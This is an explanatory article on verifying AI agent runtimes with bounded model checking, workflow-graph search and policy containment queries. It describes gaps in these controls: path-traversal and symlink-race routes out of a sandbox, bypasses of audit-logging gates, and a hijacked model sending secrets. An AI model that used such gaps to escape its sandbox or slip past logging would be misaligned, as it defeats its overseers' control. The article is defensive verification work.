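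1. It replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop body, each inside an "if" that tests the loop condition. This is called unrolling or unwinding. Recursive calls get the same treatment.
2. It gives a variable a new name at each assignment. The statements `y = x` and `y = y + 1` become the equations `y1 = x1` and `y2 = y1 + 1`.
3. It combines these equations with the requirement that at least one assertion fails, and passes the result to a solver.

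A solution gives the inputs and the path that lead to the failure. Kroening and colleagues demonstrate this on a short function that returns the absolute value of an integer. With overflow checks on, CBMC reports that the function fails for the input −2,147,483,648, because a signed 32-bit integer cannot hold the corresponding positive number. With those checks off, CBMC reports "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" for the same function, but only because the code contains no assertions to check.

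Kani does the same for Rust by translating the program into CBMC's internal format. The engineer writes a proof harness, which looks like a unit test but leaves the inputs unspecified, so the solver considers every value of the given type. The harness can restrict the inputs with an assumption. Delmas and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make a proof worthless, because every assertion passes if no input satisfies the assumption.

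The bound in these tools usually counts loop iterations rather than steps of the whole system, though CBMC can also limit the number of instructions on a path. Either kind of bound can be too small to reveal a violation. In one of Kroening and colleagues' examples, a program that takes and releases a lock, the checker finds no violation with a bound of 1 but finds one with a bound of 2.

### When the bound was too small

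An unwinding assertion checks whether CBMC unrolled a loop far enough. CBMC places it after the last copy of the loop body to check that the loop condition is false there. The assertion passes only if no run needs another iteration, and if it fails, CBMC can print a run that does. Kroening and colleagues report that, for a binary search over 16 elements, the assertion passes at a bound of 6 and fails at any lower bound.

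If the engineer turns these assertions off, the tool leaves the longer runs out of its search and can still report success. The DePaul University lecture slide *CBMC Algorithm* shows a loop that counts up from x to y and stores the number of iterations in z. The statement `assume(false)` follows three copies of the loop body and discards any run that would continue. If the program then asserted that z is at most 3, every remaining run would satisfy the assertion and the tool would report success, but the real program would fail when x is 0 and y is 4.

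So "no violation up to k" can mean different things for the same program:

| Rule's assertions | Unwinding assertions | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| pass | all pass | No run of the program breaks the rule, however long, for the inputs the harness allows |
| pass | at least one fails | No run breaks the rule while every loop stays within its bound; longer runs exist, and the tool has not checked them |
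| pass | turned off | No run breaks the rule while every loop stays within its bound; longer runs may or may not exist |

According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a bounded check in CPAchecker, another checker, returns TRUE only if it has fully unrolled every loop. If it hasn't, and it finds no violation, it returns UNKNOWN. CBMC has generated unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0, according to the manual page that Ubuntu hosts. Diffblue's *CProver manual* says that setting an unwinding bound without these assertions triggers a warning about unsound results.

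If the rule's own assertion fails, the violation is normally real, even if the bound was too small for a proof. The exception is the partial loops option, which lets a run leave a loop before its condition becomes false. Diffblue notes that a counterexample found this way may not exist in the original program.

The main loop of an agent runtime has no fixed limit, since the language model can always request another tool call. The unwinding assertion will therefore fail however many times an engineer unrolls the loop. The code that handles a single tool call may well have short loops that the checker can unroll completely, but a guarantee for the whole session needs induction.

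### Contracts in Kani

Kani supports induction over code through loop contracts. The engineer writes an invariant for the loop, and Kani checks that it holds on entry. Kani then assigns arbitrary values that satisfy the invariant to the variables the loop may change, runs the body once more and checks the invariant again. This is the same argument as for E + d ≤ D, and an engineer could in principle attach that invariant to the gateway's main loop. The solver examines the loop body only twice, however many times the loop runs. Kani can also prove that a loop terminates if the engineer supplies a quantity that decreases with each iteration. Without a termination proof, the invariant still holds for as long as the loop runs.

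Delmas and colleagues show the benefit of loop contracts on a function in Firecracker, the program that runs virtual machines for Amazon's Lambda service. The function computes greatest common divisors. With 64-bit inputs its loop needs at most 93 iterations, so a bound of 94 is enough for a complete proof, but the formula was so large that the solver did not finish within an hour. With a loop contract, verification took 0.54 seconds.

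The running times alone do not show, however, that the two checks had different goals. The first was meant to prove that the result divides both inputs, while the second proved only that the result is greater than zero. The loop invariant implies the stronger claim, but the solver could not complete that last step automatically.

A function contract does a similar job for function calls. It specifies what must be true before the call and what the function guarantees afterwards. Kani checks the function against its contract once, and can then use the contract in place of the function's code when verifying its callers. In Firecracker, this cut the time to verify a caller from hours to seconds. In Hifitime, a library for time calculations, 57 of 158 automatically generated harnesses had exceeded a 60-second limit, mainly because Kani rechecked the same loop inside every caller. Delmas and colleagues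 addressed this by writing a contract for the function that contained the loop.

The resulting proofs have no bound on the number of iterations, but they rest on assumptions. The harness must cover the inputs the program can receive. If the engineer replaces a system call with a hand-written substitute, the proof depends on that substitute being accurate, which Kani does not check. Kani also analyzes code as if it ran sequentially, with no threads or asynchronous tasks, so its proofs do not cover a runtime that handles several tool calls at once. It does not model some of Rust's rules about how pointers may share memory, which code marked "unsafe" can break.

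## Modelling an agent whose next action is unpredictable

The gateway's Accept step took in a tool call without specifying which one. That was enough for a rule that counts calls, but the write, host and secret rules depend on what the language model requests. Engineers usually leave the language model out of the transition relation and assume that it may request anything its interface permits. They cannot include it, because the formula would need its billions of weights and every prompt it might receive.

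Suppose `R(s, c, s′)` is true when the runtime can move from state s to state s′ after receiving call c, and `C` is the set of calls that the interface accepts. The transition relation is then:

`T(s, s′) = ∃c ∈ C. R(s, c, s′)`

`∃c` means "for some call c". In a search of k steps, the solver chooses the calls along with the values of the states, so the search covers any sequence of calls that breaks the rule within k steps. *AgentVerify* (2026) describes the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside a finite-state machine. "Non-deterministic" means the description allows several next steps without giving them probabilities.

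The engineer also doesn't have to model most of what the language model reads. A malicious web page affects the run by changing the model's next call, and the description already allows any call after any page. The description must still specify what each call can do to files and the network.

### Gains and costs of assuming the worst

Any particular model produces only runs included in this description, so a safety invariant that holds for all of those runs holds whichever model is in use. But a counterexample doesn't show how likely the violation is, because the checker treats a call that the model makes every minute the same as one it would make once in a million sessions.

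The abstraction also makes some liveness properties fail automatically. For example, "the task eventually finishes" is false for any agent whose runtime sets no limit on calls, because the model may issue them forever.

A counterexample is false if the real system cannot produce it. This usually happens because the description leaves out a condition. Suppose the runtime disables the download tool once the agent has read a key, but the engineer's description omits that condition. The checker will report a read followed by a download, which the real runtime would refuse. Adding the condition removes the false counterexample but makes the search larger. A sequence that only a hijacked model would request is still a real counterexample, because the runtime is supposed to stop it.

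The other cost is the number of branches. A write call can name more paths than any search could list one by one, so the engineer groups calls by what the rules need to distinguish. Six groups are enough for the write, host and secret rules:

- write inside `/work`
- write anywhere else
- send to the approved host
- send to any other host
- read a secret
- do anything else

Merging the last two groups would make the secret rule impossible to state. Splitting the first into one group per file would create many more branches without helping to check any of these rules. *AgentVerify* describes the same trade-off. Each of its states records a category (such as tool or memory), an operation and a resource, which gives about 120 states for its test agent.

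The grouping relies on code that assigns each real call to a group. If that code puts `/work/../etc/hosts` in the first group, the search will still succeed and the agent will still write to a system file.

*AgentVerify* defines its task as checking all possible runs, but its experiments check recorded ones. The reported 86.67% accuracy on 15 scenarios is therefore evidence about auditing traces after a run, not about how well a search over all possible calls works.

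### Searching a workflow graph

Many agents have less freedom than a model in an open loop because their developers write a workflow graph. Each node is a step (a model call, a tool call or a request for human approval), and each edge is a permitted move to another step. The model may choose among the edges but cannot add one. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically extracts these graphs from the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Engineers using a general model checker would have to describe the graph by hand.

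Agentproof runs two kinds of check. The first, structural checks, examines only the graph and finds problems such as a node with no exit. In one test workflow, which sorts email, the developer added a step that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but did not connect it to the sending step. The tool reports the path from the start to the draft step, where the run gets stuck. Tests that used only urgent emails would miss this error.

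For rules about the order of events, Agentproof compiles each rule into a finite automaton and searches the graph and the automaton together. To see how this works, suppose the coding agent's workflow has six nodes: start, choose, read key, download, test and finish. From "choose", the model can go to any of the last four, and it returns to "choose" after all of them except "finish". An automaton for the secret rule has three states: clean, tainted and violated. (Agentproof's rule language has no operators for the past, so it has no direct way to state this rule, but the search is the same for any automaton.)

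The search visits pairs of a node and an automaton state. It starts at (start, clean), and reading the key leads to (choose, tainted). Because (choose, clean) and (choose, tainted) are different pairs, the search visits "choose" a second time, which a search of the graph alone would not do. It therefore finds the path start → choose → read key → choose → download, which breaks the rule.

There are at most 6 × 3 = 18 pairs, so the search soon runs out of new ones. If it has found no violation by then, the rule holds for runs of any length, because every loop leads back to a pair that the search has already visited. This exhaustive graph search differs from bounded checking, which unrolls k steps and leaves step k + 1 unexamined unless it also has a completeness threshold or an induction proof. Some Agentproof rules include a deadline, such as "anonymise personal data within three steps of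 fetching it", but the deadline does not limit the search.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects (reported as 27%), and ten failed a rule requiring human approval (reported as 55%). The researchers acknowledge that these numbers don't estimate how common such faults are in real products, because they designed the set to include representative defects.

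The 55% figure needs careful interpretation because the check behind it tests only whether the graph contains a human-approval node anywhere. A workflow with an approval step on an irrelevant branch would pass. Xavier and colleagues report one false positive and a precision of 0.75 for this check, excluding "arguable" findings, which implies three clear violations, one false alarm and six arguable cases. A stricter check deletes all the human nodes and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable from the start. If it is, some path avoids approval. This is much closer to what an owner would want. Both versions depend on recognising human nodes, which the LangGraph extractor does by looking for "human" in the node's name.

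The example temporal rule for approving deployments is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where `F` means "at some later time". Under the paper's definition, a violation occurs only if a second deployment comes before an approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never calls `tool:approve` passes. The language has no past operators, so it cannot directly require approval before deployment.

The combined search found one violation that testing missed. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random traces for each workflow and checked them against 15 rules. In one workflow, none of the ten traces took a path that lacked the required human review, but the search found that path. The largest search visited 24 pairs. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. Xavier and colleagues don't report how long the combined search takes at that size, or measure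 how often the tool reports a path that the program's routing conditions would rule out.

### Bugs that a bare graph does not show

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with better evidence about real faults. It collected 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as workflow bugs. Only about a quarter of these bugs were visible in the workflow graph's nodes and edges alone. The rest depended on how steps behave. For example, if two parallel steps write to the same shared variable, the variable's merge rule determines whether one result is lost, and a bare graph does not include that rule.

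Their tool, Apsis, adds such facts to the graph as labels and looks for twelve kinds of bug pattern. Like Agentproof, it treats a router's choice among known targets as non-deterministic and does not unroll the workflow. It treats any edge it cannot resolve as unsafe. One pattern finds loops with no exit, such as an analysis step that sends its work to a verification step that always sends it back. Chen and colleagues base this example on an incident in which a runaway loop ran up a bill of $47,000. The graph shows that such a run can never finish, while a search of k steps could show only that it had not finished by step k.

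On 135 buggy workflows and their corrected versions, Apsis found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct. With the structural patterns alone, it found 50% of the bugs. Given the same task, the language models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4 found 77% to 88% of the bugs but also raised alarms on 49% to 67% of the corrected workflows. Newer models may do better. Apsis also found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source projects. By publication, the maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

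I find this much more convincing than the Agentproof benchmark as evidence that static checks are useful, but it supports a different kind of claim. Apsis checks for known kinds of mistakes, and it missed 16% of the bugs in a test set limited to bugs with a static signature. A workflow that matches none of its patterns may still send a private key to a stranger. Agentproof's combined search can prove that a graph obeys a particular rule, if the extracted graph is accurate.

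### Sessions as sequences of symbolic calls

Bounded model checking is more useful when there is no small graph to search. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies it to skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each skill has a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as reading files in one directory or contacting one host. Static analysis checks that the scripts stay within the manifest, and a dispatcher rejects tool calls outside it. Bounded model checking then examines whole sessions.

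A session is a sequence of symbolic tool calls e₁, …, eₙ, in which a call may stand for a whole pattern of paths or hosts. A function g gives the runtime's decision on each call, either admit or deny, and the audit log `L` stores each call with its decision. The solver looks for a step i that satisfies:

`worldᵢ ≠ worldᵢ₋₁ ∧ (eᵢ, admit) ∉ L`

In words, something in the world changed, but the log contains no matching admitted call. As before, the solver may choose any calls.

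This formula covers half of a stricter requirement from a companion paper. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) requires the log to match a run's effects exactly. The runtime takes snapshots of a set of files or other objects before and after a run, then compares the changes with the log's records of approved actions that succeeded. The changes and records must contain the same operations on the same targets, the same number of times. A change without a record suggests that something bypassed the gate, and a record without a change suggests a forged entry or an action that silently failed. The session formula detects only changes without records, so it would miss a log entry for a deletion that never happened.

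In tests of the correspondence, Metere injected faults into 21,600 simulated runs and left 5,400 clean. The comparison caught every fault and raised no false alarms. Each kind of fault breaks the correspondence by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the comparison code works.

The correspondence is also weaker than it may sound. It ignores content, so if the owner approves one line for a file and the runtime writes another, the check passes. It doesn't cover reading a secret, because reading changes nothing. An unlogged change that something reverses before the second snapshot leaves no difference to find. Nor does the correspondence establish the order of events. A runtime that performed every action first and wrote the records later would pass, even though it breaks the owner's logging rule. (Metere's runtime does append a request and a decision to the log before an irreversible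 action.)

A more basic problem is that the session search can find a real bypass, such as a file-editing tool that skips the gate, only if the engineer includes that route in the description. In this encoding, the log contains every call and its decision by definition, so a violation requires a call that the gate denied but that changed the world anyway. If the description lets only admitted calls change the world, no such step can exist, and a solver could prove this for sessions of any length by examining a single step. Metere assumes that the runtime is correct, which excludes such bypasses from the start.

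### Can the bound match the transaction buffer?

A bounded search needs a justification for its bound. Metere argues that the bound can equal the horizon of the runtime's transaction buffer, which holds recent actions so that the runtime can undo them. The runtime compares the log with the world whenever it flushes the buffer, typically after about 100 calls. By this argument, the solver checks the skill before use and finds any violation that fits within the buffer, and the comparison at the flush later catches any longer one, so nobody needs to calculate a completeness threshold.

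With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, Metere counts 11<sup>8</sup> sequences of eight calls, or about 2.1 × 10<sup>8</sup>, which a program can enumerate. For 100 calls the count is 11<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>104</sup>, which is too many for any computer to enumerate.

According to *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), which documents the framework containing the code, the search checks every sequence up to a default bound of 8. Metere confirms that the released code needs no solver. The paper on verification methods, however, reports a worked example in which the solver Z3 found no violation at a bound of 100 within a few seconds.

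A solver can reach 100 calls only if it rules out huge numbers of sequences at once. Suppose the gate's future behavior depends only on whether the agent has read a secret and whether the last call has a record. Then there are four states, with 11 possible calls from each. Checking those 44 combinations covers sessions of every length, since two histories that lead to the same state have the same possible futures. Z3's result is quite plausible if the gate is this simple. If the state includes the full log, every history leads to a different state and this shortcut no longer works. The engineer then has to replace the log with a summary, as the history variables did for the temporal rules, or supply an inductive invariant. A gate with spending limits or expiring approvals would need a larger summary, and the worked example doesn't show how the search would perform on such a gate.

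Even with a fast solver, the horizon would be a problem because *enclawed* limits the buffer by memory, by default half of the machine's RAM, rather than by number of calls. The buffer might hold thousands of small actions, but one large action could push out many earlier ones. The argument would work only if the runtime forced a comparison after a fixed number of calls.

The solver's search also starts from the initial state, so it covers only the first window of 100 calls. The second window starts from whatever state the first one left behind, perhaps with a secret already in the prompt. To cover later windows, the solver would have to start from every state that satisfies some invariant, which amounts to induction over windows. Without that, only the runtime comparison protects the session after the first window.

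The runtime can compare an effect with its record only after the effect has happened, which is too late if the effect is irreversible. In the companion paper, only reversible actions go through the buffer, and an irreversible action, such as sending an email, runs as soon as it is approved. The later paper instead describes the buffer as flushing irreversible calls. In either design, the runtime could detect an unlogged email and stop the session, but it could not recall the email. It can still undo a reversible file edit, unless the buffer has run out of room and committed the edit automatically.

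The evidence for the bounded session search consists of the worked example, a suite of 53 unit tests and a demonstration skill. In the worked example, static analysis found that a script for summarising web pages also wrote to a cache directory that its manifest did not declare. This finding is useful, but it came from analysing the script, not from the session search. None of the evidence measures how often the search finds faults in real skills.

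### Longer plans and new code

As a description gains variables, its number of states grows rapidly, which is known as state explosion. Each independent yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Having several agents makes this worse because the checker has to check combinations of their states. Two agents with 120 states each have 14,400 combinations, and five have about 25 billion. If the agents act at different times, the checker also has to cover the possible orders of their steps. Two agents taking ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways.

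If an agent commits to a plan in advance, the plan's length matters less, because checking one fixed sequence of calls against a rule takes time roughly proportional to its length. Checking every sequence the agent might choose takes much longer, and agents often revise their plans after seeing a tool's output. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable, captured the intended meaning of the rules, and kept the agent useful.

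A graph extracted before the run is also of little use if the agent can change it. Some frameworks let a running program add agents or alter the permitted moves. Xavier and colleagues note that their guarantees may then fail unless the tool also checks the new graph. Chen and colleagues point out that the language model can choose the next step by returning a name during the run, and that this name may not match any step. Apsis can include a nested workflow only if the nested workflow is available when the program builds the main one.

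Metere freezes skills for the whole session. If the agent edits a skill, the runtime requires approval for the edit, and the new version must be verified before the next session. This keeps the earlier verification result valid, but it would severely restrict a coding agent, whose job is to write and run programs. The static analysis in the paper on verification methods treats constructs that run newly generated code as capable of any effect, so a skill that uses them cannot reach the highest verification level.

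The coding agent's workflow graph may contain little more than a model node and a shell node, with an edge in each direction. The shell node can run a script that did not exist when the engineer checked the graph. If the description allows that node to do anything, the checker will immediately find a write outside `/work`. The engineer can instead describe a shell command as any effect the sandbox permits. One step in the description then covers every script the agent might write, but the proof that the agent never writes outside `/work` depends on the sandbox's policy and code.

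## Checking a sandbox's policy and code before use

A sandbox can fail because its policy allows too much or because the code that enforces the policy has a bug. For example, a policy that lets the agent contact any host allows it to break the host rule, even if the code is correct. A bug in how the code handles some paths may let the agent write to `/etc/hosts` even if the policy forbids it. Engineers check the policy and the code separately, usually with different tools.

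### Comparing a policy with the owner's boundary

Suppose the coding agent's package server accepts uploads as well as downloads. The host rule allows both, so the owner sets a tighter boundary under which the agent may only download, and only from two parts of the server. An engineer or a language model then writes the detailed policy that the sandbox will enforce. We can check this policy with a containment query, which tests whether the policy allows any request that the boundary forbids.

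Each request has a host h, a method m (GET for a download, POST for an upload) and a path p. The boundary is:

`B(h, m, p) = (h = packages.example) ∧ (m = GET) ∧ (p starts with /simple/ or /files/)`

The policy has two rules and allows a request if either one matches:

| Rule | Host | Method | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | `packages.example` | GET | starts with `/simple/` |
| Files | `packages.example` | any | starts with `/files/` |

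If `N` is true for the requests that the policy allows, the containment query is:

`∃h, m, p. N(h, m, p) ∧ ¬B(h, m, p)`

A request that matches the Index rule satisfies all three conditions of the boundary, so it cannot be a counterexample. A request that matches the Files rule satisfies the host and path conditions but may have the wrong method. The solver might return a POST request to `/files/a`, which would let the agent upload a file.

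Perhaps the engineer wrote "any" because the download program sends a HEAD request, which asks for a file's size, before each GET. Limiting the Files rule to GET and HEAD stops the uploads, but the solver now returns a HEAD request, this time because the boundary is too strict. Once the owner adds HEAD to the boundary, the query has no solution, so the policy stays within the boundary.

A policy that allows nothing would also pass. To catch this, the engineer can run the reverse query, which looks for a request that the boundary allows but the policy refuses. Here the solver returns a HEAD request for `/simple/a`. If neither query has a solution, the policy and the boundary allow exactly the same requests. The same two queries can check that a rewritten policy allows the same requests as the old one.

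### Why the query has no step bound

A stateless policy decides each request from that request's own fields, so if no single request can cross the boundary, no sequence of requests can, however long. Checking the policy uses SMT solving but is not bounded model checking, because there is no transition relation to unroll and therefore no bound *k*. The solver can cover infinitely many paths because it works on conditions such as "starts with `/files/`" instead of listing the paths. It may still fail to reach a result, because some combinations of string operations and arithmetic are too hard for it.

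A containment query covers only individual requests, so it cannot check the secret rule by itself. If the runtime attaches the `tainted` flag to each request, the query can show that the policy refuses every send marked as tainted. Checking that the runtime sets the flag at the right time requires a bounded search or an invariant, because the timing depends on a sequence of steps.

### Three policy checkers

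OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for AI agents, confines each agent to a sandbox and passes its network traffic through a supervisor outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a policy prover that compares a policy's permissions with a boundary set by the operator. The prover either establishes that the permissions stay within the boundary or returns a concrete action that exceeds it. The comparison includes access that comes from service providers, which someone reading only the policy might miss.

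The proof applies to the permissions as the prover models them. For example, the supervisor can allow reads and block writes through the same service only for certain protocols, such as HTTP, and only if the operator has configured this. For other traffic, an accurate model would presumably have to treat permission to connect as permission to read and write. The proof also assumes that the supervisor and the operating system enforce the policy correctly.

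Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language for writing conditions on requests. Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, uses it in some of its admission rules. In August 2026, Google released a verifier that translates CEL into formulas for the solver Z3. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent rewrites a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. The agent's version is `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`, which allows port 443 everywhere because `&&` binds more tightly than `||`. The verifier compares the two versions and returns a request to port 443 outside production as a counterexample.

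An engineer can also give the verifier assumptions and assertions. For a containment query, the engineer would assume that the boundary forbids the request and assert that the policy refuses it. In another of Google's examples, the engineer assumes that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and the verifier finds that the policy still admits a privileged program to production.

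Applications can add their own functions to CEL, but the verifier cannot analyze these functions unless someone has mapped them to formulas. If a possible violation depends on an unmapped function, the verifier reports "Inconclusive". Google claims that every violation the verifier reports is therefore a real bug, but this also requires the translation from CEL to be accurate. The verifier uses bounded model checking only to limit how deeply it compares nested data, such as lists of lists. This bound is unrelated to the number of requests.

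Amazon designed Cedar for this kind of analysis from the start. Google's *Common Expressions For Portable Policy and Beyond* (2024) listed formal verification among Cedar's features two years before CEL had its own verifier. The Cedar project also maintains a formal specification of the language in the proof assistant Lean and uses differential random testing, which runs the specification and the real implementation on the same random inputs and compares their answers. This helps check whether the program that evaluates policies does so correctly, which containment queries don't cover. Random testing could still miss a rare disagreement.

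AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview in December 2026, also helps write the policy. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. A language model drafts rules from materials the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

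Greenlight goes beyond stateless queries. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says its rules can depend on earlier events in a task and its solver considers every order in which the agent could call its tools. It can therefore look for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, like reading the key and then downloading. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) also reports that Greenlight looks for risky combinations of access.

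Dickson credits AWS with documenting the limits of these proofs:

- The analysis trusts what tools report, so it does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified".
- A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling.
- The permission check covers only the runtime and gateway that the team names. The agent may have a route through a different gateway.
- Some checks are inconclusive.

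The third limit is the problem of complete mediation again. Dickson also warns that mathematics can show that rules are consistent, but not that they are the right rules. This is a serious concern when a language model drafts the rules, because models often mistranslated English requirements into Cedar in tests by Zhou and colleagues. A containment query gives no protection if the same model writes both the policy and the boundary and misinterprets the owner's requirements the same way in both. The boundary should therefore be short enough for the owner to check by hand.

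It is too early to judge how well Greenlight works. The early users Pogorelec names, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, have announced plans for it but no results.

### A proof harness for a path check

Now suppose that the policy is right and the runtime enforces the write rule with a function called `allowed`, which accepts any path that starts with `/work`. A Kani proof harness for it could look like this:

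```
#[kani::proof]
fn check_path() {
    let bytes: [u8; N] = kani::any();
    let len: usize = kani::any();
    kani::assume(len <= N);
    let path = &bytes[..len];
    if allowed(path) {
        assert!(inside_work(path));
    }
}
```

`kani::any()` stands for an arbitrary value, so the solver covers every path of at most N characters. The function `inside_work` is the specification. It splits the path at each slash, ignores empty parts and `.`, removes the previous part at each `..`, and checks that the first remaining part is `work`.

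The result depends on N:

| What `allowed` tests | N | Result |
|---|---|---|
| path starts with `/work` | 5 | no violation |
| path starts with `/work` | 6 | accepts `/worka` |
| path starts with `/work/` | 7 | no violation |
| path starts with `/work/` | 8 | accepts `/work/..` |

With five characters, the only path the function accepts is `/work`. With six, it also accepts `/worka`, which is a different directory. The programmer can fix this by testing for `/work/`, with the final slash, but that version accepts `/work/..`, which leads to the root directory. The agent cannot overwrite a directory as if it were a file, but `/work/../a`, two characters longer, names a file in the root directory.

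Unwinding assertions would not have revealed that N was too small. They pass with N = 5 because the harness never supplies a longer path, so every loop over the characters finishes within its bound. Linux accepts paths of about 4,000 characters, but a harness with an array that long could be very slow to check.

A simpler function is easier to prove correct for paths of any length. Suppose `allowed` accepts a path only if it starts with `/work/` and has no part equal to `..`. The loop invariant is that the first part is `work` and no part so far is `..`. Each further part either preserves the invariant or makes the function reject the path, and without `..` nothing can remove `work` from the front. The function rejects some harmless paths, such as `/work/src/../tests`. The harness above would not report this, because it checks only paths that the function accepts.

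The specification can also be wrong. If the engineer had written `inside_work` as another test for the prefix `/work`, the original function would have passed for every N.

### Stubs for the operating system

The file a path leads to depends on the file system as well as the path's text. If `/work/link` is a symbolic link (an entry that redirects to another location) to `/etc`, a write to `/work/link/hosts` changes `/etc/hosts`. The runtime therefore has to query the operating system to find out where the path leads.

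The solver cannot run the operating system, so the engineer replaces the system call with a stub, a short function that can return any result the real call might. For this call, the stub returns either an error or an arbitrary absolute path with no links and no `..`. The harness asserts that the runtime opens the file only if the returned path is inside `/work`.

Each choice in the stub is an assumption about the operating system. If the stub never returns an error, the proof doesn't cover the error-handling code, which might wrongly fall back on the original path. If the stub returns results the real call can't, Kani may report false counterexamples.

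Suppose the runtime resolves a path to check it, and the operating system resolves it again when the runtime opens the file. Between the two, a background process started by the agent could replace a directory with a link. A stub that gives the same answer both times assumes this can't happen. If the stub can give a different answer each time, the solver finds the attack: the path leads to `/work/a` during the check and to `/etc/hosts` when the runtime opens the file. Kani treats the code as sequential, so it considers interference from other processes only if the engineer represents it this way.

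### What developers prove in practice

Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined how open-source developers use bounded model checking. They collected 2,005 verification artifacts, each a harness with its settings and contracts, from 12 projects that use CBMC and 12 that use Kani. They favoured popular, mature projects from varied fields. Ten of the 12 CBMC projects are Amazon libraries or parts of FreeRTOS, an operating system that Amazon maintains, so the CBMC figures may mostly reflect one company's practices.

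The median harness was seven lines long. Developers mostly kept the tools' default checks, such as those for out-of-bounds memory access. The CBMC projects enabled 96.9% of the default checks and 52.8% of the optional ones. The Kani projects enabled all the default checks and none of the optional ones.

The default checks would not catch the mistake with `/worka`, because accepting the wrong path does not overrun memory or cause an overflow. Catching it requires a custom property that relates the function's result to its input. All 12 Kani projects had at least one such property, but only six of the CBMC projects did.

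Of the 2,005 artifacts, 97.2% ran to completion, with a median time of 0.62 seconds. None reported a violation of the property being checked, and two failed only their unwinding assertions. Developers have usually fixed the code or the harness before they publish it, so the lack of violations tells us little about how many bugs these harnesses found during development.

The median artifact covered 98% of the lines it could reach. But the projects had between 35 and 12,570 functions, and the artifacts for any one project together covered between 1 and 264 of them. The share of functions covered was low in large projects and generally fell as project size increased.

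The researchers found specification errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of those harnesses still passed. One was in s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the TLS encryption protocol. The assertion `(hi << 8) | lo == *dest` was meant to check that two bytes combine into the stored number. C evaluates `==` before `|`, so if the high byte is not zero, the assertion is true whatever the stored number is. In x86_64, a Rust library for working with processor hardware, a condition that was always true left one proof with no inputs to check. A language model flagged the suspected errors and one researcher reviewed them, so others may have gone unnoticed.

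The sample includes some isolation software. Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for Amazon, has 35 Kani artifacts in a codebase of about 114,000 lines. One harness checks that the budget, capacity and burst allowance in its rate limiter stay consistent. Another checks that the times from a stub for the system clock never go backwards. Spacewasm, an interpreter for WebAssembly (a code format often used to run untrusted programs in isolated memory), has 72 artifacts. One of them checks that allocating a page of memory raises the total in use by exactly the size of the page. The small operating system kernel nonos-microkernel has 108 artifacts in 42 of its 52 modules.

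These proofs about components are useful, but they do not prove that a program cannot escape the sandbox. Isolation also depends on functions that have no harness and on how the components work together. For Firecracker, it depends on the Linux kernel and the processor as well.

### Using language models to set up the checks

Writing a harness and a contract for each of thousands of functions would take people a long time. BMC-Agent, the system presented in *Agentic Model Checking*, uses language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 in the tests) for much of this work and a model checker to decide each query. The language models propose contracts, choose the bounds and optional checks, and write programs to reproduce suspected bugs. Ordinary code builds the harnesses, and a language model repairs any that do not compile.

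One example is a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking how many are available:

1. The language model proposes a contract which requires only that the pointer is not null.
2. CBMC returns a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable.
3. BMC-Agent checks whether any existing caller could cause this, and finds none.
4. The language model tightens the contract to require four readable bytes.
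5. CBMC proves the function safe under the new contract. BMC-Agent then uses the contract as a stub when it checks the function's callers.

Tightening a contract can also hide a real bug, because a strong enough precondition rules out any counterexample. BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to check that known callers cannot violate the new precondition, but this check does not cover future callers. Suppose every current caller removes `..` from a path before passing it to `allowed`. BMC-Agent could adopt "the path contains no `..`" as a precondition and report that the function is safe. If a programmer later adds a file-editing tool that passes paths unchanged, that result does not apply to it.

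On 27 benchmark tasks from an Amazon C library, BMC-Agent and CBMC alone both proved 18 of the 20 safe programs and found all seven bugs. The language models helped more on 29 tasks built from Linux device drivers, each with a known reachable error. BMC-Agent found 18 of the errors, CPAchecker 13 and CBMC alone 10. The driver programs are much larger, so much of the gain probably comes from BMC-Agent checking one function at a time.

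BMC-Agent also found bugs in real software. Its developers proposed 42 fixes to Linux, and the maintainers had merged 14 of them by 23 November 2026. Many of the merged fixes correct how code handles failures. For example, one driver turned off a device's clock after an attempt to suspend the device had failed. BMC-Agent's developers confirmed another 68 defects in 11 other projects, 32 of them in the bootloader U-Boot, by reading the source code. The merged fixes are stronger evidence because the Linux maintainers judged them independently.

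The most relevant test for sandbox and logging rules is on VibeOS, a small operating system written largely with language models. BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs, of which 21 were real, at an estimated cost of 15 cents per function. FM-Agent, which uses a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, reported 120, of which 20 were real. In six of FM-Agent's bugs, a function violated its documented behavior or performed steps in the wrong order, such as validating something after an unsafe operation. BMC-Agent found no bugs of this kind.

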